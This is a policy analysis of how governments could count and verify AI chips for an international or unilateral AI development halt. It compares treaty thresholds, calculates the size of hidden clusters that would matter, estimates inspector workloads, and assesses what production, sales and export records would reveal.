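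Friedman argues that the United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions that Washington is most likely to refuse. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He notes that Plan A reports individual estimates of only 3–15% for the chance that its scenario happens, and puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%.

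His argument is easier to assess in the form of a simple inequality. A government has reason to sign only if:

value of the deal if both sides keep it − (chance of undetected cheating × cost of being cheated) > value of having no deal

A better count reduces the chance of undetected cheating, and so makes the second term smaller. But if Beijing prefers no deal to one that everyone complies with, it would not sign even if the count were perfect. Friedman thinks this is the case, or close to it.

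IFP gives the best available answer. It argues from nuclear arms control that states often need to be able to verify an agreement before they will enter one. In terms of the inequality, there may be deals that both governments would prefer to no deal but that neither will sign while it expects the other to cheat. Better counting would make those deals possible. Whether any exist between the United States and China depends on the two governments' interests, so chip records can't settle the question.

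A halt by one country would not require the bargain, but some of Friedman's doubts would still apply. He points out that private companies own America's laboratories and data centers, that several agencies have overlapping powers, and that courts would hear the owners' claims. A president who ordered a count might not have the staff or legal authority to carry it out. China's government can direct companies and mobilize industry more easily, but Friedman considers it poorly suited to independent auditing and truthful disclosure about military projects. He criticizes Plan A for assuming that each country has the strengths of both.

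He also argues that verification requires trust. Plan A calls for declarations and new monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, and much of the necessary technical work has not started or is behind schedule. Even with the equipment in place, each side would have to trust the other's initial declaration of how many chips it had, because a chip missing from that declaration would never get a monitor. A registry begun in peacetime would help most with this problem, because records that companies filed before negotiations began would be harder to tailor to the talks.

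Friedman supports some cooperation. He would start with narrow obligations, such as requiring governments to notify each other about certain activities and allow limited access to declared civilian clusters, and would treat Plan A as a distant possibility. Governments would then have partial records when a crisis came, which is less than the registry's supporters want but more than exists today.

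### Where the disagreement is about facts

Some of the dispute is about politics and values, but much of it turns on questions that evidence could answer, at least in part:

- How many chips could stay hidden, and for how long, before a halt failed?
- How far beyond the first buyer can investigators follow a chip using records that companies already keep?
- How many chips have already been smuggled, resold privately or left out of the records altogether?
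- Can satellites and power records reveal a site with a few thousand chips, or only the largest data centers?
- Can chips that are already installed report their location reliably enough to replace some inspections?
- Can one government check another's declaration well enough to notice a covert project if the other government is helping to hide it?

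## How complete and how quick the count would have to be

Any count would miss some chips, so governments would have to decide how many they could accept missing. The size of the training run that the missing chips could complete is a better guide than a percentage, because 1% of the installed base is a larger number of chips every year.

### How many missing chips would matter

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) it takes. For a group of chips:

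operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

A government that found 99% of the chips could still miss enough of them to nearly repeat the largest known training run in three months. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100-equivalents early in 2026, and 1% of that is 150,000. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Running at 40% of that speed, a single cluster of 150,000 would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of training compute for any model was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4.

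The result depends on the number format, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic". On those assumptions the same cluster would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, more than twice the Grok 4 estimate.

Grok 4 may no longer be close to the record for training compute. Nobody appears to have published a compute estimate for the closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the trained model private. If the largest of them took four times as many operations to train as Grok 4, the 150,000 chips would need about a year to match it.

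The same formula gives the number of chips a hidden project would need for a run of a given size. The table assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, the more cautious assumptions. Dividing the table's chip counts by 2.5 gives the counts under Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

| Size of the training run | Chips to finish in 90 days | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (the draft treaty's limit) | 320 | 80 | 26 |
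| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 800 | 260 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 40,000 | 13,000 |

This assumes that one group controls the chips and can network them. Chips exchange results constantly during training, and the internet is far slower than the connections inside a cluster. If the missing 150,000 chips were in sets of ten, held by 15,000 owners who had never reported them, nobody could use them for a large run without first gathering them. A state that had split the same chips among 30 sites of 5,000 could use them for one much more easily. An inventory that misses 1% of the chips could therefore be adequate or useless, depending on who has the missing ones.

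### Sixteen chips or half a million

The draft treaty sets its standard by cluster size. Sets of chips below the 16-H100 threshold may stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them or moves them between sites to avoid monitoring. The treaty also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Their arithmetic is right, since 16 chips at their assumed speed perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, so 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds and 10²⁴ take a hundred times as long. According to the notes to another version of the treaty, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, owners of undeclared chips could reach the lower limit but would find the upper one somewhat impractical. The 16-chip threshold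 also spares hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. The notes allow for lowering it to eight chips.

The threshold leaves a gap because the draft also bans more than 10²³ operations of post-training, or further training of a finished model, on models that existed before the treaty. The rule is there because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would perform 10²³ operations in 73 days, so somebody with that many undeclared chips could download a strong model and break the rule in about that time.

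Plan A allows for a far larger hidden stock. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project using the missing 1.5% of computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The covert project in the scenario is smaller, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, but on the cautious assumptions it could still perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in its first year, or 12 times the Grok 4 estimate.

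The MIRI researchers want to find 16 chips, while the AI Futures Project thinks the world could tolerate half a million missing chips for years. Much of the difference comes from what each group counts as failure. Scher and colleagues at MIRI set their training limit at 10²⁴ operations because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods and wanted a margin in case methods improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already in public use, took three times as many operations to train. The decade in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is the time to reach a much more extreme outcome, an AI that lets one country dominate the others.

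The plans also differ in whether legal projects keep advancing. In Plan A, companies keep training models openly, and the covert project competes with a world that has about 200 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The AI Futures Project explains in *Additional research for Plan A* that algorithms would spread to covert projects but computing power would not, so the plan relies on adding chips and holds back new algorithms. Under a complete halt, the legal projects would stop advancing, and a much smaller covert project could overtake them.

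Better algorithms would make any hidden stock more dangerous. Scher and colleagues point out that if the operations needed for a given capability keep falling threefold a year, the smallest cluster that governments have to find shrinks just as fast. They also cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind most current language models), cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

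In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. If so, even a few thousand missing chips would be too many. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so small laboratories are unlikely to make such a discovery. Neither reader can settle the matter, but the safety of leaving half a million chips unaccounted for depends heavily on the second reader being right.

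The scenario's deal begins a year before AI can take over the work of programmers. The AI Futures Project says covert projects would be "much more worrying" if the deal began after that point. A government that ordered a halt in an emergency might well be starting late by this measure, so it should not assume that it had a decade.

A reasonable standard for a halt lies between 16 chips and half a million. A hidden project that could perform a run of Grok 4's size within a year would be a serious breach, especially since the same number of operations would probably produce a better model in 2027 than it did in 2025. Such a project would need between 16,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the number format and utilization. The inventory would have to show that no single group was hiding more than a few tens of thousands, which is less than 0.1% of an installed base of 50 million.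 It could miss many more chips in total if they were spread across enough groups.

That standard would tighten over time. If efficiency tripled each year, about 1,500 chips could do the same work three years later as 40,000 in the first year of a halt. Bans on research might slow these gains, but governments would probably have to keep searching for smaller clusters long after the first inventory.

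Governments could not meet the standard just by subtracting the chips found from the chips sold. Even if company books were accurate to within 0.5%, the uncertainty on 50 million chips would be 250,000, several times the size of the project that governments most need to rule out. They would also need evidence about particular buyers and buildings.

### How soon each cluster has to be found

The appendix to the draft treaty gives a deadline for registering clusters of each size, counted from the day the treaty takes effect. The deadlines follow a pattern when compared with the time each cluster would need to break the 10²⁴ limit.

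| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest sites, each deadline falls about when a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues put the largest clusters first partly because these could reach the limits soonest. The deadlines are therefore a good guide to how fast a count needs to be under the draft's rules, but much weaker evidence of how long it would take, because nobody has timed a search.

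The Day 1 deadline is realistic only if officials already know where the big sites are, since the draft elsewhere allows days or weeks to locate them. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest a slower schedule. Owners would declare and centralize sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. That would give intelligence services time to build up their search. But a site just under 100,000 could go unregistered for 40 days, and even one with 10,000 could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, 35 times the draft's limit.

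Another drawback, according to the notes, is that stages may give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. This matters most for small clusters. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 1,250 eight-chip servers, and removing them would take many workers and trucks. A cluster of 100 H100s has only about a dozen servers, and its owner might have three months before an inspector came.

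Governments could avoid much of this by requiring all owners to report at once, even if the inspections happen in stages. The appendix to the draft treaty requires every owner above the threshold to report on the first day, while officials go straight to the largest data centers to stop anyone removing chips. If an owner reported 100 chips on the first day and an inspector found only 60 on day 90, the owner would have to explain the difference. An owner who reported nothing would still benefit from the delay, so governments need to check the first reports against sales records before inspectors reach the small sites.

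A state acting alone has an advantage because it can issue its order without warning, whereas treaty negotiations would give owners months of notice.

### Chips that arrive during the count

The stock would also grow while officials counted it. If sales in 2026 add about 30 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's growth rate implies, that is about 80,000 a day. Over the draft treaty's 120 days, sales would add about 10 million, a fifth of an installed base of 50 million. A week's deliveries would exceed 1% of the base.

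Even a perfect inventory of the chips that existed when the count began could therefore be badly out of date by the time it ended. Governments would have to stop new deliveries or record each one from the start. Either should be easier than finding chips already delivered, but it would have to happen immediately. Two weeks of unrecorded deliveries would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, far more than any hidden project in the table above would need.

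### How many inspectors it would take

The closest thing the US already does is the end-use check. The US Commerce Department's internal auditor, the OIG, describes two kinds: checks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants an export licence, and visits after shipment to verify that the goods went where they should have. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls these checks a critical element of the bureau's work.

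The Bureau is a small agency. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports that the Bureau had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013. Those positions cover licensing and administration as well as enforcement. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American defense think tank CNAS, calls the Bureau under-resourced and says that its enforcement budget has fallen in real terms while its duties have grown.

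Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that owners could declare. If the total stock were 50 million H100-equivalents and the other 1% were in small clusters, inspectors would have to account for roughly 500,000 of them. The number of visits would depend on the average size of a cluster, which nobody knows. The table assumes either that an agency like the Bureau could make 1,500 visits a year or that dedicated two-person teams could each inspect one site every two days.

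| Average small cluster | Sites to visit | Time at 1,500 visits a year | Inspectors needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 8 months | 40 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 5,000 | over 3 years | 200 |
| 30 H100-equivalents | about 17,000 | 11 years | about 670 |

These figures are illustrations, and the 1,500 is a round assumption rather than a reported total. The sites are also spread over the whole world, so no single government would have to visit all of them. Visits at the pace of ordinary export enforcement would probably miss a 100-day deadline by years, but a few hundred inspectors working only on this could meet it, and that is a modest number for a large country. For comparison, Scher and colleagues note that international inspectors monitor just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and that verifying the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons took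 hundreds of inspections in its first few years.

A few hundred random visits to the sites that reported would probably expose any widespread false reporting, so governments would not need to visit them all. Most inspectors could then look for undeclared clusters. The number of visits that search would take is harder to estimate because many leads would be wrong. If only one suspicious building in ten contained AI chips, finding 500 hidden clusters would take 5,000 visits, as many as inspecting every site in the middle row.

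An end-use check is also an imperfect model for an inventory visit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a bill to station more export officers abroad, describes the checks as a way to verify that buyers use exported goods as their licences require. An inspector taking an inventory would have to record models and serial numbers, and perhaps look for chips in storage. But most inventory visits would be domestic, and officials could compel owners to let them in.

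The paperwork looks more manageable. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, one of its offices answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries from exporters that year, or about 140 per working day. A similar office could probably handle declarations from several thousand owners, though investigators would have to follow up on the suspicious ones.

Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* reports that the Bureau requested $450 million, up from $235 million, and another 1,077 positions, including 290 enforcement agents and 40 export control officers abroad. If Congress approved the request, the new agents alone would outnumber the 200 inspectors in the middle row of the table, but they would already have other work.

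### What governments could do beforehand

GAO found that the Bureau has no long-term workforce plan and works out its staffing needs each year as part of its budget request. A government that began recruiting after a halt might therefore have few trained inspectors ready within 120 days. It could borrow customs officers, tax investigators and private auditors if it had already trained them to recognize AI servers and read their serial numbers.

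Ordinary disruptions could also use up much of the time. A person familiar with the Bureau told Transport Topics (*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, 2026) that a 43-day government shutdown was one reason the Bureau processed fewer licences in 2025. A shutdown that long would take up more than a third of the draft treaty's 120 days, unless Congress had exempted the inspectors beforehand.

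The cheapest preparation is to order chip designers, server makers, distributors and data-center operators to preserve their sales, delivery, repair and disposal records, including those they would normally delete. Officials would not have to read the records until a halt. Governments could issue the order now, and it would lose much of its value if they waited, because they may never recover a deleted delivery record, even though they can hire more inspectors later.

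A list of known sites would save the most time in the first days. A large country's security agencies and energy regulators probably already know about most sites on its territory with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the information may be spread across separate offices. One office could combine it, add a contact for each site, and update it every few months. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to share the locations of their large data centers before any treaty. They also suggest funding trial searches that use satellite images and other public information. These trials would measure how long it takes to find a site of a given size, a figure governments don't have today.

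Before a halt, operators could install tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit how much data leaves a building, so that inspectors would only have to check the equipment on arrival. Governments could also draft the reporting form in advance, with one list of chip models and one way to convert them into H100-equivalents, so that owners wouldn't spend the first weeks asking which chips counted.

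American officials would also need to settle compensation for chip owners. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could take over chips by eminent domain, the government's power to seize private property for public use if it pays for it. At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying 500,000 H100-equivalents to move them out of small clusters could cost around $16 billion. Letting owners keep their chips in a monitored facility would cost much less, but the government would need to have the space ready.

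## What production, sales and export records would show

Companies record a good deal about an AI chip while they are making and selling it, and much less once it is in use.

| Stage | Who has the records | What they usually reveal | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, memory and packaging | TSMC, memory makers, packaging plants | A count for each designer | Company's choice |
| Finished chips | Chip designer | A count, serial numbers and the first customer | Five years if exported, otherwise company's choice |
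| Servers | Server makers and distributors | The next buyer and a delivery address | The same |
| Installation | First owner or data-center operator | The owner and the exact place | Usually as long as the chip is in use |
| Warranty and support | Chip designer or server maker | Who had the chip when it failed | Company's choice |
| Loans and leases | Lender or leasing company | The owner, and sometimes the place | Probably until the debt is repaid |

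The last column is rough because no general American rule requires companies to keep the history of an AI chip sold within the United States. Tax and accounting laws require them to keep invoices for some years, but an invoice doesn't have to list serial numbers.

### From wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85–95% of the world's capacity for making advanced processors. It makes them on silicon wafers, each holding dozens of AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing). A few companies, such as SK Hynix and Micron, make the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that are packaged with the dies.

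Outsiders have to estimate the number of wafers from revenue. TSMC reported $8.01 billion in revenue from its 3-nanometer process in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch divides this by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer to get about 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. Epoch's figure was 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, perhaps because the real price varies by customer and product. Many of those wafers become processors for phones and other devices rather than AI chips.

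Officials with access to TSMC's books could skip these estimates and read how many wafers it delivered for each customer. Packaging records would probably give a better count. Virtually all high-end AI chips go through one TSMC packaging process, known as CoWoS, and the factory discards many faulty dies before this step, so fewer of them would be counted. Officials could also check chip counts against memory deliveries. If a designer reported 1 million chips with eight memory stacks each, but its suppliers had delivered 10 million stacks, officials could ask what happened to the other 2 million.

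Factories would also hold many unfinished chips on the day of a halt. Epoch assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's wafer about 10 weeks before the designer sells the chip. If sales run at about 80,000 H100-equivalents a day, as the growth trend implies for 2026, roughly 5.6 million H100-equivalents would have finished wafers but not yet be sold.

Designers also keep finished chips in stock. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so this was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI owned. A count that began with sales would miss unsold stock, which Epoch's sales figures also exclude. Officials should start from production and inspect the designer's warehouse too.

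### From the designer to the data center

Data-center chips and servers normally carry serial numbers, which a designer needs to check whether it sold a returned chip. The designer's shipping records would link those numbers to the first customer, but often not to later owners. A 2023 estimate that Epoch AI cites put complete Nvidia-built H100 servers at 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest.

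An investigator would therefore need the server maker's record of which chips went into which server. Without it, Nvidia's list of chips and a data center's list of servers have no number in common, and someone would have to read the number of every chip inside the servers. Server makers probably keep such records for repairs, though their completeness likely varies by company. Distributors are less likely to have them, since a company that only resells sealed boxes has little reason to record what is inside.

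The first owner's records are the most useful, because they show which rack each server is in. The five hyperscalers' records could therefore show where most of the installed base is, as well as who owns it. The quality of smaller buyers' records would vary much more.

Warranty and support records are patchy, but they can show where a chip went after it was sold. If an owner in one country bought a chip in 2024 and a company in another asked for a repair in 2026, the serial number would show that the chip had moved. But most chips don't fail in a given year, and anyone hiding a chip would avoid asking its maker for help.

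Lenders have a stronger reason to keep track of chips. Epoch AI notes that a cluster may be collateral for a loan even when one technology company owns it outright. A lender that can seize the chips if the borrower defaults will probably want a list of them, and perhaps a promise not to move them. These records would be most useful for finding chips held by neoclouds that borrow heavily to buy them, and no help in finding chips that a state or a rich company bought with cash.

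### Estimating sales from the outside

Epoch AI has none of these private records and works mainly from what companies tell investors. For Nvidia and AMD the basic calculation is:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Each term on the right is uncertain. Nvidia reports its data-center computing revenue every quarter, but Epoch has to estimate each chip model's share of that revenue from remarks on earnings calls, and chip prices from news reports and analysts. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible values to produce a range.

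One of the few checks on Epoch's estimates comes from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for $100 billion, not counting China, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the same chips, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. It used a higher average price and estimated 4.3 million, close to Huang's figure.

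The match was worse for Blackwell chips. Huang said 6 million, but he counted the two dies in each package separately, so his figures imply 3 million chips. Epoch's model gives 2.54 million. The difference of 460,000 chips is equivalent to more than 1 million H100s, since each Blackwell counts as about 2.5. If officials asked only for "the number of GPUs" on a form, the answers could cause the same confusion.

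Counting Google's TPUs requires a longer chain of estimates because Google doesn't normally sell them. It buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Epoch assigns about 65% of this to custom processors and most of that, about $12 billion, to Google. To convert the $12 billion into a number of chips, Epoch estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin. This gives a price between $9,800 and $14,700 for the seventh-generation TPU. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean more chips for the same revenue.

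Epoch is least confident in its estimates for Amazon. Amazon's disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips greatly narrowed the uncertainty for that model, but the company said the chips had "landed", which could mean that it had received them or that they were running. For Amazon's older chips, Epoch's estimate for 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million. These chips are weak, so this uncertainty has only a modest effect on the estimate of total computing power.

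The world total also leaves out some designers entirely. Meta has disclosed deploying "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, and Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Groq also make AI chips. Epoch thinks the missing designers account for less than 10% of the world's computing power. On a total of 20 million H100-equivalents, that could still be up to about 2 million, so a government would need a broader list of companies than Epoch's.

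Epoch AI's figures are precise enough to establish that the installed base is around 20 million chips, rather than 5 million or 100 million, but they can't be used to find a hidden cluster of 40,000. If governments read the companies' books, they would no longer have to estimate prices or the mix of models, and the error in the number sold should fall from tens of percent to a few percent or less. They would also get Nvidia's customer list, whereas Epoch has to divide Nvidia's chips among the hyperscalers using estimates of what each company spends.

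The books would still contain mistakes. Accountants check that revenue is right, but they may care much less whether a warranty replacement is recorded as a new chip. A sale on the last day of a quarter may also appear in the seller's figures before it appears in the buyer's.

### What an exporter has to report

Exporters usually file an electronic form when goods leave the United States. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 758*, the bureau uses these filings for export control and the Census Bureau uses them for trade statistics. *Electronic Export Information data elements*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists what the form must contain. For an AI server, this includes the exporter, a description, the quantity, the value, the date, the recipient, the country of destination and the export licence number, if there is one.

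This resembles a registry entry, except that it lists only the recipient the exporter knows about at the time. If a foreign distributor buys servers for its inventory and the exporter doesn't know who will use them, the exporter names the distributor. The form has categories for resellers and for "Other/Unknown". The regulation warns exporters to take special care before naming any of eight places as the final destination, including Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, because goods from the United States often pass through them.

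The export form has no field for a chip's serial number, though it has one for a used car's identification number. Exporters also report quantity in whatever unit the trade classification specifies, which may not be chips. One line for 100 servers could mean 800 chips or some other number, depending on the model.

American export filings also miss most installed chips. A company in California doesn't have to file one when it sells chips to a data center in Texas. About 75% of the computing performance recorded in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* was in the United States, and many of those chips would have entered the country and stayed. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't require an American export filing either. Taiwan's customs service may have a record of that shipment, so Taiwan's cooperation would be important to any count made after a decision to halt.

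### How long exporters keep the documents

Contracts, letters and invoices support each filing and often contain more information than the form. The Census Bureau's *Record Retention* (2013) explains that everyone involved in an export, including the carrier, should keep these documents for five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762*, the current rules on export records, also sets a five-year period, which restarts if the company learns that someone has re-exported or diverted the goods.

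Five years is long enough for most of the chips that matter now. Nvidia first shipped the H100 in late 2022, so the earliest export documents for it would expire in late 2027. Documents for the first shipments of its predecessor, the A100, could already have expired in 2025. But most of the computing power to be counted in 2027 would be in chips with much newer documents.

Export records may not identify individual chips, because the rules require exporters to keep serial numbers for certain firearms but not for AI chips. An exporter must keep any invoice or letter that includes a chip's serial number, but doesn't have to record the number on these documents. The rules also exempt exporters from keeping most warranty certificates, which are among the documents most likely to link a serial number to a customer.

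American regulators have required more detailed records in special cases. Companies with certain licences to export to Libya had to record where in the country the buyer intended to use the goods, who might have temporary access to them, and when they were used up, destroyed or sent elsewhere. A similar rule for AI chips would give investigators much of the information they need, but it would depend on exporters learning what happened to the chips years after the sale.

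Some exporters also have to collect statements from their customers about who will receive the goods and what they are for. The record-keeping rules mention two, a Chinese end-user statement and a statement by the final recipient and the purchaser. In a count made after a decision to halt, these statements would be useful mainly for identifying a person who made a promise and can be asked about it, but they wouldn't establish that the chips are still with the recipient.

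### The January 2026 rule on the H200

The most detailed paperwork now applies to a small group of chips. Until January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse American exporters licences to sell Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers each application individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions. It expects about 100 more applications a year.

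Several conditions concern the customer. The exporter must describe the security of the building where the chips will go and confirm that they are not for military use. The recipient must explain how it will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. If customers in China, Russia or six other listed places will rent the chips over the internet, the exporter must name them. An ordinary export filing would not give the Bureau these names, and anyone counting the chips later would have to get them from the cloud company.

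Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as stated in the application. The laboratory can test a representative sample of its own choosing, and it must have no financial interest in the sale. This should stop an exporter from shipping a stronger chip under the name of a weaker one, but it does not stop a buyer from later moving the chips to a place where they are not allowed.

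The condition most useful for counting limits exports of a given model to China, measured in computing power, to half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States. To prove it has met this limit, the exporter must report how many units of that model it has shipped to American customers. The Bureau therefore gets a domestic total for each model in an application, even though the domestic sales required no filing. It doesn't get the buyers' names or addresses.

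The rule does not require serial numbers or reports on where the chips are after delivery. The Bureau could add these requirements to an individual licence, and the laboratory could conveniently collect the serial numbers because every shipment passes through it. Even then, the records would give a good account only of chips sold legally to China, which Washington has the least reason to worry about.

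### Who could be forced to answer

After a decision to halt, American officials could first use their existing powers over exporters. Under the export rules, the Bureau can ask a company in the United States for any record it must keep, and can issue a subpoena if the company refuses. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Commerce Department can go to court. Companies abroad must also produce the records the rules require them to keep, but an American court may have little practical power over a distributor with no business or property in the United States.

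Once the Bureau of Industry and Security or another agency asks a company for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without written permission, including after the five-year retention period ends. Officials could therefore preserve many export records without a new law, before or after a halt, by sending a letter to each large chip designer, server maker and distributor.

Domestic sales are harder to trace because the record-keeping rules in export law cover only exports and some related transactions. The most obvious tool for tracing them is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand certain information from industry for national defense. President Biden used it in his October 2023 executive order on AI to require owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second,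 or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A new order could set a much lower threshold and require sellers to report. But Congress has to renew much of the Act periodically, and owners might argue in court that counting chips for a halt goes beyond what the Act allows. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president demand records, but only for dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so it would fit a data center with a Chinese owner better than an American start-up with 50 chips.

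The safest basis for the count would be a law requiring every seller and owner above a certain size to report, with penalties for false answers. Congress could pass it in advance and have it take effect when the president declares a halt. Other countries would need their own laws, and the count would be weakest in countries without one.

### The balance, and why it is not enough

With all the reports in hand, officials could work out how many chips they had failed to account for:

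unexplained = made − scrapped − verified

"Verified" chips would include those in warehouses and designers' stock if an inspector had confirmed them. The calculation is simple, but its result is a small difference between very large numbers, so even small errors in those numbers can be larger than the result.

Suppose that manufacturers had made 15 million H100-equivalents, that owners had scrapped 300,000, and that inspectors had verified 14.5 million. That would leave 200,000 unexplained. If the production figure could be off by 2%, or 300,000, in either direction, the result could range from 500,000 missing to 100,000 more accounted for than were made. Officials could not tell whether the gap came from a large covert project or an accounting mistake. A hidden project that could repeat Grok 4's training run within a year would need at most about 40,000 H100-equivalents, well within that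 margin of error.

More inspections would not reduce the error from the production figure. If inspectors verified another 100,000 chips, the unexplained amount would fall to 100,000, but that error would still be 300,000. The figure for scrapped chips adds its own error, because owners often have no certificate proving that a chip was destroyed.

Nuclear inspectors do a similar subtraction for plutonium and uranium. When the material is a powder or a liquid, they have to weigh and sample it, and every measurement is slightly off. Chips are easier because they come in whole units, and each can have its own serial number, so officials can compare lists of individual chips rather than only totals.

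In that comparison, the designers supply the serial number of every chip they made, and officials cross off those that inspectors have seen or that owners have proved they destroyed. This leaves a list of individual chips, each with its last known holder. The 2% error disappears because officials are checking individual chips instead of subtracting one total from another. Investigators can then ask the company that bought 8,000 of the listed chips where they are.

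Matching chips to manufacturers' lists works only if the lists are complete and each identifying number belongs to one chip. The lists would be incomplete if a manufacturer made chips without recording them, or if a government refused to hand over its manufacturers' lists. An owner could also copy a declared chip's number onto a hidden one, and inspectors would catch the duplicate only if they saw both chips. Inspectors would also have to read numbers from the chips themselves, at least in a sample of servers, because a label on the outside of a server doesn't prove that its original chips are still inside.

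Ordinary mistakes would cause false alarms as well. If officials compared records for 10 million chips and 0.1% of the records were wrong or missing, about 10,000 chips would be listed as unexplained even though nobody had hidden them. Most of these errors would probably be scattered across many owners, so a block of several thousand unexplained chips from one order would deserve attention first.

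Custom chips can be harder to check than Nvidia's. Nvidia and its customers are separate companies, so officials can compare their records. Google designs TPUs and has so far kept nearly all of them, so it could supply both the list of chips made and the list of chips held. Officials would need Broadcom's and TSMC's figures to check those lists. Amazon also has outside manufacturing partners for Trainium, and officials could use those partners' records in the same way.

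### Chips made in China

Production, sales and export records are least useful for counting chips that Chinese companies design and make. Beijing could order Huawei to report its production as easily as Washington could order Nvidia to, but other governments would have to estimate it, and the published estimates differ widely.

Huawei's main AI chips are the Ascend 910B and the stronger 910C. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of the two combined, and the research firm Bernstein about 700,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. Epoch AI suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI gives more weight to SemiAnalysis's work because it is more detailed, and arrives at about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents.

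Epoch's 90% range for the computing power of those chips is 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. That range spans 170,000, more than four times the size of the hidden project that a halt would most need to rule out, which is roughly 40,000. The range also holds only if Epoch was right to set aside the Commerce Department's much lower figure. An outsider could not tell from totals like these whether Beijing had left 40,000 H100-equivalents out of its declaration.

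Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is easier to track because it is listed in Shanghai and publishes its figures. Its annual report lists 127,673 chips of all kinds produced in 2025 and 117,436 sold. After subtracting an estimate of the small chips sold for use outside data centers, Epoch concludes that about 110,000 of those sold were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. Each has about a quarter of the computing power of an H100, so the year's sales came to roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents. That is about enough for one covert project large enough to be worrying, but Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026.

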